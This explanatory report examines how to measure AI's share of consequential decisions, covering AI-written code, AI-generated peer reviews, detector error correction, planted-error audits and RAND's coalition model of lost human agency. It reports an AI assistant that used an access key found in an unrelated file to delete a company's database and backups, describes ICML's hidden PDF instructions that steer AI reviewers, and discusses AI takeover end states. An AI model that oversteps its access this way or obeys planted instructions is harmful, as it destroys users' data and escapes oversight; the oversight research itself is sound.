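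Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest a less arbitrary way to weight decisions. They multiply how often a person or system makes decisions by the decisions' average impact and by their reach, the number of processes or targets each one affects. Impact is still a matter of judgment, but reach can often be counted. The lender's new refusal threshold changed 60 of every 1,000 drafts, so if the impact on each applicant is the same, that one decision should count as much as 60 individual refusals.

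Shu and Wei multiply the result by the fraction of decisions that can take effect without "substantive external reversal" to get from activity to control. For the lender's drafter, that fraction is zero if any signature counts as a substantive check, and 0.9 if only the files that the officer studies count as checked. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't settle which reading is right, but most of the disagreement about AI's share of decisions comes from this choice.

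### AI-written code

Programmers keep their code in systems that record every change, so software companies have unusually good data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

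Figures for the rest of the industry are less solid. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, but notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. The available numbers count different things:

| Figure | AI's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude |
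| Anthropic's leaders, public estimates | 90% or more | Code in general, including scripts and experiments |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers have to approve |
| Sonar's survey, for 2025 | 42% on average | Respondents' estimates of code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" |

Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code that ordinary programs generated. For example, if Claude writes 80 of every 100 lines, a person writes 10 and an ordinary program generates 10, Claude's share is 80% of all lines but 89% of the lines that Claude or a person wrote.

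Meta's target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they contribute. If all engineers contributed equal amounts of code and Meta only just met the target, they could be using AI for as little as 49% of the company's code. Using AI for a piece of code doesn't mean that AI wrote all of it.

Counting lines instead of merged changes can change whether AI or people appear to contribute more code. Say a team merges ten changes. AI writes two of them, each with 2,000 lines of automated tests, and people write the other eight, each with 100 lines. AI's share is 83% by lines and 20% by merged changes.

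Auditors can also count commits tagged as AI-assisted. A commit is a saved set of changes with a message describing it, and the message can end with a tag such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, add this tag to their own work by default. A count of tags will tend to miss AI help, because programmers can delete the tag and code they paste in from a chatbot usually has none. Treating every tagged commit as entirely AI-written would overstate AI help, because the tag looks the same whether AI wrote one line of the commit or all of it.

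A broader measure is the share of projects on GitHub, the largest site for storing code, that have any activity by coding agents. Anthropic found that this share has more than doubled since late 2025. A project in which an agent fixed one typo counts as much as one that agents wrote from scratch.

None of these figures measures a share of decisions. At the lender, the rule "refuse below 620" might be a single line of code among thousands, and its origin matters more than who wrote the tests. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this increase in volume almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

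### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

A peer review is closer to a consequential decision than a line of code is, because it helps determine whether a paper gets published. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, several reviewers score each paper and an area chair weighs their reviews. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference.

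Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran ICLR reviews through a detector made by Pangram, which sells such tools. The detector sorts text into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found at least some AI involvement in more than half. The reported share therefore depends on how much AI involvement a review must have to be counted.

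To check for false alarms, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. This is good evidence that the 21% isn't mostly false alarms, although the vendor ran the test itself and people's writing may have changed since 2022. The test doesn't measure how many AI-written reviews the detector misses, and Emi gives no figure for that.

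Reviews that contained more AI-generated text tended to give papers higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were handing over their judgment as well as their writing, because scores shouldn't change if AI only polished the prose. But reviewers in a hurry might both use AI and score generously. A fairer test would compare reviews of the same paper, and then compare each reviewer's scores with their scores from before AI was available.

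The detector also can't tell apart the two officers described earlier. It may flag a reviewer who reads a paper closely, lists five flaws and has AI write them up, but miss one who asks AI for a verdict and rewrites it in their own words.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After complaints in November 2025, ICLR said it would use detectors only to find suspicious cases. It also said that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organizers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had labeled entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated this label as one sign of low quality among others, much like a review being very short. ICLR says it will remove reviewers from the pool if area chairs repeatedly flag them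 for poor reviews.

The conference was stricter about papers with invented references, because invented references are easier to prove. Software compared each paper's references with databases and a web search, at least three people checked every paper it flagged, and the organizers rejected all confirmed cases. They didn't need to know how much of a paper AI had written, because anyone could verify the error.

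### Declarations, detectors and audits

Asking people is the easiest way to estimate AI's share, but they have reason to hide AI use when the rules forbid it and to exaggerate it when their employer has set a target for it, as Meta has. Sonar's respondents also had to judge for themselves what counts as significant assistance.

A detector doesn't depend on honesty, but its count needs correcting for two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written reviews that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written reviews that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of AI-written reviews is π, then

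share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a detector that flags 20% of reviews, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimate is

π = (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 20.5%

The correction is small here because the detector's errors nearly cancel out. In 1,000 reviews, it correctly flags about 184 of the 205 that AI wrote and wrongly flags about 16 of the other 795. The total of 200 is close to the true count, but AI did not write 8% of the flagged reviews. A conference could reasonably publish such an estimate, but it would be unfair to punish a reviewer because of a flag alone.

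ICLR reduced this risk by requiring both detectors to agree. If each had the error rates above and they erred independently, the false alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%, while the share of AI-written reviews that went undetected would rise from 10% to 19%. Detectors that look for similar patterns will often make the same mistakes, so the real drop in false alarms is probably smaller.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the error rates used. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.98, the same 20% flag rate would mean a true share of 12.5%. The original detector is useless for measuring rare behavior because false alarms alone should lead it to flag 2% of reviews. If it flagged only 1%, the formula would give a negative share.

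For 2026, another AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asked reviewers whether they preferred to work without AI or with limited help from it, and assigned the no-AI rule only to people who had accepted it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference checked whether they followed the rule. ICML hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a person wouldn't see but an AI model would read, telling the model to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person then checked every match.

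The conference found 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken the rule, and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among them. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false accusation among all the reviews under the no-AI rule at 0.0001. The 795 reviews are a minimum, because the test misses many cases. Models usually followed the hidden instruction, but the method was public for almost all of the review period, so a careful reviewer could remove the phrases.

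The detected violations make up about 1% of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI. A rate used to assess whether declarations are reliable should count only reviews under the no-AI rule. If those were half of all reviews, the detected violation rate would be 2%.

For most organizations, a sampled audit would be the best method. The auditor draws decisions at random and uses drafts, event logs and interviews, or a provenance graph if there is one, to reconstruct how each decision began. In the company with 950 small decisions and 50 large ones, a random sample of 100 would include only about five large decisions. It would be better to examine all 50 large decisions and 100 of the small ones.

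If 80 of those 100 began with AI, the true share among all small decisions is probably between 73% and 87%. With the weight of 100, this uncertainty moves the combined share by only about one percentage point in either direction, because small decisions carry less than a sixth of the total weight. The auditor can also run a detector on the sampled texts to measure its real error rates, then use the corrected detector on everything else.

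### When heavy use leaves people in control

A high share may mean only that AI is useful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. People who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost control of anything important, and many would be glad of the help. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this problem is unsolved and list it among the questions that need research.

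One of Anthropic's own projects illustrates the objection. In April 2026, the company published a project in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic, the agents designed 100% of the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

The AI-originated share can also stay the same while people lose control. If the hypothetical lender's AI system drafts every answer, the share is 100% in both years described at the start, even though the officer studied half of the files in the first year and only a tenth two years later.

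Auditors therefore need other evidence alongside the share. The post on disempowerment suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given way to find out whether they can still predict how the system will behave. An auditor could show officers ten new applications and ask what the drafter will propose and where it is likely to go wrong. Officers who can't answer have little basis for deciding which drafts to check.

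Interviews can reveal a loss of control that counts would miss. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so the published remarks can't show how common this feeling is. People also misjudge their own work with AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, but Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. People may be no better at judging how much control they have.

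An auditor can test what approvers do in practice by planting errors of the kind the AI system makes and counting how many they catch, as with the test refusals for insurers' doctors. In software, the planted bugs must never reach customers.

Consider two loan teams. In team A, 90% of decisions begin with AI, and officers catch 36 of 40 planted errors. In team B, only 40% begin with AI, but officers catch 4 of 40. The share of all decisions that begin with AI and in which a similar error would get through is

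- Team A: 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) = 9%
- Team B: 0.40 × (1 − 0.10) = 36%

Team A uses AI more than twice as much as the other team but is a quarter as exposed to its mistakes. A manager who looked only at the AI-originated share would wrongly conclude that Team A is more exposed.

The auditor should include correct drafts too, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing offer of a smaller loan. If an AI system also reviews the drafts, the auditor should add some errors after that step. Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change to its code before it is merged, so a bug planted before Claude's review might never reach the human reviewer, and the test would measure how well Claude catches bugs instead.

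A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such tests concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to set up. The tests also miss institutional problems, such as staff who see an error but fear liability if they act on it, or managers who respond too slowly. The auditor can cover part of this gap by checking whether each flag would have led to a correction in time. If officers flag 30 of 40 planted errors but the lender would have corrected only 10 of them before the letters went out, its safeguard works 25% of the time.

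Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI produces more code. A company with this problem can slow down, let AI do more of the reviewing or accept quicker human checks. The AI-originated share would be the same in all three cases, so the company would have to repeat the planted-error test after each change to find out whether its reviews were missing more errors.

### Who publishes such a share

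None of the figures above is a share of consequential decisions. The closest measures to that are probably the ones Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The headline result, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, was that Claude leads 25% of the work of building the company's next models.

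A few months earlier, the same company had attributed more than 80% of its merged code to the same AI model. The two figures are compatible because a model can write most of the code without leading the work. The 25% is more relevant to control, but it still measures work, and a project Claude leads can include both trivial choices and ones that affect the whole company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports activity, including AI agent use, lines of code changed and research experiments.

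Outsiders have trouble checking such numbers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor its measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the extent and the limits of such access. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

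EU law already requires something similar for content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must tell the user whether they used automated means to make the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also send these explanations to a public database, where anyone can count them. But "automated" covers filters that use a fixed list of banned words as well as AI, and a database entry can't show whether an employee who confirmed a removal had looked at the post.

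## RAND's coalition model: measuring who can settle a choice

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure whether anyone had the power to decide differently, which a count of AI-originated decisions does not show. Their report for the American research organization RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, treats AI systems as members of the groups that make decisions and tracks which members a group needs to settle a choice.

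The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black developed it in the 20th.

### Decisive and minimal coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of participants who together can settle a choice, whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

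Suppose the invented lender has a credit committee for large loans, and its three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, decide by majority. Any two of them can settle an application. All three can too, but they don't need the third vote, so the minimal coalitions are the three pairs.

The lender then changes the rule so a loan needs the AI system's recommendation and one member's approval. The minimal coalitions are now the AI system paired with Ana, Ben or Chloe. Since the AI system belongs to all of them, it has a veto, and the three people can't grant a loan it doesn't recommend even if they all agree. If the lender later lets the AI system decide alone, the only minimal coalition is the AI system.

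Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which choices), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. For the committee, five possible rules compare like this:

| Rule | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions that include the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three people must agree | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe leaves, and Ana and Ben must agree | 1 | 2 | 0 |
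| The AI system gets a vote, and three of four must agree | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The AI system and one person must agree | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The AI system decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Majority rule and the rule that gives the AI system a veto produce the same number of minimal coalitions, of the same size but with different members. Giving the AI system a vote makes the coalitions larger, so two people who agree can no longer settle anything by themselves, even though the larger size looks like an extra check.

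Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an older measure of each member's power in 1954. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which that member's arrival makes the coalition decisive. Under majority rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a third of the power. Under the veto rule, the AI system's arrival makes the coalition decisive in 18 of the 24 orders, so it has 75% of the power and each person has about 8%.

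Who can settle a choice can also depend on the outcome. If an application without both approvals counts as refused, the AI system can refuse it alone by withholding its recommendation. The people can refuse a loan that the AI system favors only if all three withhold approval. An auditor should therefore separately identify the coalitions that can grant a loan and those that can refuse one.

### How people lose their say

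Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when someone leaves and nobody replaces them. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, for example by getting a vote. In AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

An AI system can control an agenda without belonging to any of the coalitions that vote. Suppose the committee members rank three answers to an application like this:

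| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
| Ben | Smaller loan | Refusal | Full loan |
| Chloe | Refusal | Full loan | Smaller loan |

Two of the three committee members prefer a full loan to a smaller one, two prefer a smaller loan to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full loan. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back for the last vote always wins. An AI system that schedules the votes can therefore produce any of the three results, even though a fair majority decides each vote.

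If the AI system instead leaves the smaller loan off the list, an auditor who considers only the options the committee saw will find the same three pairs.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee reaches that state for large loans when the AI system decides on them alone. The lender as a whole reaches it only if the AI system is decisive for every choice, including whether to switch the system off.

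The condition describes concentrated power, which can arise with or without AI. A sole owner who decides everything meets it, and so do two business partners who must agree on everything. Whether it is a sign of lost human control depends on who belongs to that last coalition.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why the end state might be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. These predictions are plausible, but they don't follow from the definition and need evidence of their own.

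### Coalitions according to the rules

To fill in the model, an auditor can start with the responsibility matrix and the software's permissions. For each choice, the auditor lists the possible results, finds every group that could bring about each result, and removes any members the group doesn't need.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this for three AI coding agents. Its test is slightly weaker than Moon and Boudreaux's, because a group only has to be able to produce an outcome, not prevail over everyone else. In the paper's example, a bank employee wants to compensate a client. Without access to payments, no coalition can do it. With direct access, the employee can do it alone. If the bank requires a payment reviewer, the minimal coalition is the employee and the reviewer.

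Chen and colleagues then examined 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, under 13 configurations. When OpenAI's Codex has to ask for approval, it can achieve 53% of the outcomes alone and needs the user for nearly all the rest. With full access, it can achieve all of them alone. Full access raises the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, so it mainly removes the user from the coalitions.

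RAND's results for Google's Gemini CLI are a good argument against relying on coalition size. In the default mode, 473 of 552 achievable outcomes need the user's confirmation, and an outcome needs 1.86 participants on average. In a mode called Yolo, only seven outcomes need the user. But if an AI reviewer checks the assistant's actions in Yolo mode, the average is 1.99, higher than in the default mode. A company that reported only the average would appear to have more oversight after removing people from almost every decision.

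At the lender, the matrix and the software permissions could already conflict. The matrix makes the credit manager accountable for the refusal threshold, but if the software lets the model owner change that threshold without approval, the model owner is a minimal coalition of one.

### Coalitions according to what happens

Past decisions can produce a third answer. Under the lender's rules, the credit officer alone is decisive for an ordinary application, because the officer can reject any draft. Suppose, as before, that the officer would disagree with one in ten informed drafts after studying the file. The example from the start then works out like this for every 1,000 applications:

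| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the officer would disagree with | 50 | 90 |
| Drafts the officer overrules | 25 | 9 |
| Disagreements in which the draft stands | 50% | 90% |

The officer is the only minimal coalition in both years if the auditor goes by the rules. If the auditor goes by outcomes, the drafter has become close to decisive, though not strictly so, since even one overruled draft shows that the officer can prevail. The auditor would need to set a threshold for counting the drafter as decisive, and the drafter qualifies at 90% but not at 95%. Reporting the percentage itself avoids having to choose a threshold.

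Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of tasks an AI system handles. The lender's override rate falls from 2.5% to 0.9%, which could mean that people defer to the AI more or that its drafts have improved. An experiment can test whether people agree with the drafts or just defer to them.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, ran such an experiment with 50 analysts, who each used an AI agent to study data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this and were free to disagree, but they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they followed the agent in a share *s* of decisions and matched it by chance in half of the others, then

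*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* = 0.72

Under the rules, each analyst could settle a choice alone, but judged by outcomes, the agent settled about 72% of these choices. The analysts might have resisted more if the agent had favored an indefensible option, so the result doesn't show that they had lost the ability to overrule it. Interviews would have missed the agent's influence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

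Approval prompts produce a similar mismatch. The rule requires the agent and a person to agree, but the person usually does not stop the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

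Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The same person can therefore be a real member of the coalition for plans and a nominal one for individual commands. An auditor who combined the two into one choice, such as "approve the agent's work", would miss that difference.

### Where the model strains

The model counts AI systems as participants, but an AI system's decision may follow from a choice a person made earlier. The lender's drafter refuses an applicant with a score of 612 because the model owner chose a threshold of 620. If the auditor lists only the drafter, the audit misses the model owner's power. It would be better to list the model owner for choosing the threshold and the drafter for whatever it adds in individual cases. Counting participants also assumes that they are separate. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may make the same mistakes,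 and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a full participant, however independent or diligent it is.

**Someone has to list the choices.** The result depends on which choices are on the list and, as with AI's share of decisions, on how much each one counts. The most dangerous choices may be ones that nobody thought to include. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026) describes how an AI assistant at the software company PocketOS hit a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file and deleted the company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. The assistant was a minimal coalition of one for that choice, but a list of the decisions PocketOS had delegated is unlikely to have included deleting the database and its backups.

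**A shift toward AI may be an improvement.** In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The gap may be smaller in real work, because Anthropic was promoting the check and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Replacing the person with the check would still count as a loss of human agency in RAND's model, even if it prevented more harm. Small coalitions can also be good. Anyone who sees the lender's drafter sending wrong refusals should be able to stop it without needing a second person to agree.

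### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could add the composition of coalitions to the AI risks it measures. They also want researchers to test how AI systems change human decision-making, as they already test capabilities and safety, and they want organizations to track their coalitions over time. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose.

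A minimum could require every minimal coalition to include a person, which gives people a veto over AI, or at least one minimal coalition to consist only of people, which lets them act without it. The committee that needs the AI system and one member meets the first requirement but not the second. Both requirements are weak if regulators check only the rules. Cigna's process needed a doctor's signature on every refusal, so it would have met the first requirement even if, as the patients allege, no doctor opened the files.

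In The Washington Stand, Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group, calls for NIST to set enforceable minimums. He attributes this proposal to RAND, but Moon and Boudreaux ask policymakers only to consider minimums and give NIST a role in measurement. Maginnis also wants Congress to reserve decisions for people wherever errors are irreversible. He argues partly that people answer to God for decisions over life and liberty, and machines can't.

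*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory at an earlier stage, when the AI system is being developed. It proposes that people make development choices collectively, using established voting methods. This would give them some control over the system's later influence, but it wouldn't help an officer who has one minute per file.

### Testing whether people could take over again

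Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To restore it, organizations would need to have kept the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. Maginnis would legally require federal agencies to maintain this capacity.

The lender could start by calculating how many applications its officers could handle without the drafter. If an officer signs 200 drafts in an eight-hour day but needs 15 minutes to decide an application without the drafter, the officer can handle 32 a day. The lender would need about six times as many officers to keep up, or it would fall behind by 168 applications per officer on the first day. The right to switch off the drafter is much less useful if using it would close the loan office.

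Staff may also have become worse at the work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The trials don't establish how much skill an experienced loan officer loses over several years or how quickly it returns, but they are a reason to measure both.

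As a practical test, the lender could withhold the drafts for a random sample of applications every few months. A second officer would decide the same files independently, and the lender would compare how often the two officers agreed, how fast they worked and what errors they caught with results from before it introduced the drafter. If it has no such results, it should at least begin testing now, while it still employs people who remember how to decide a loan without a draft.
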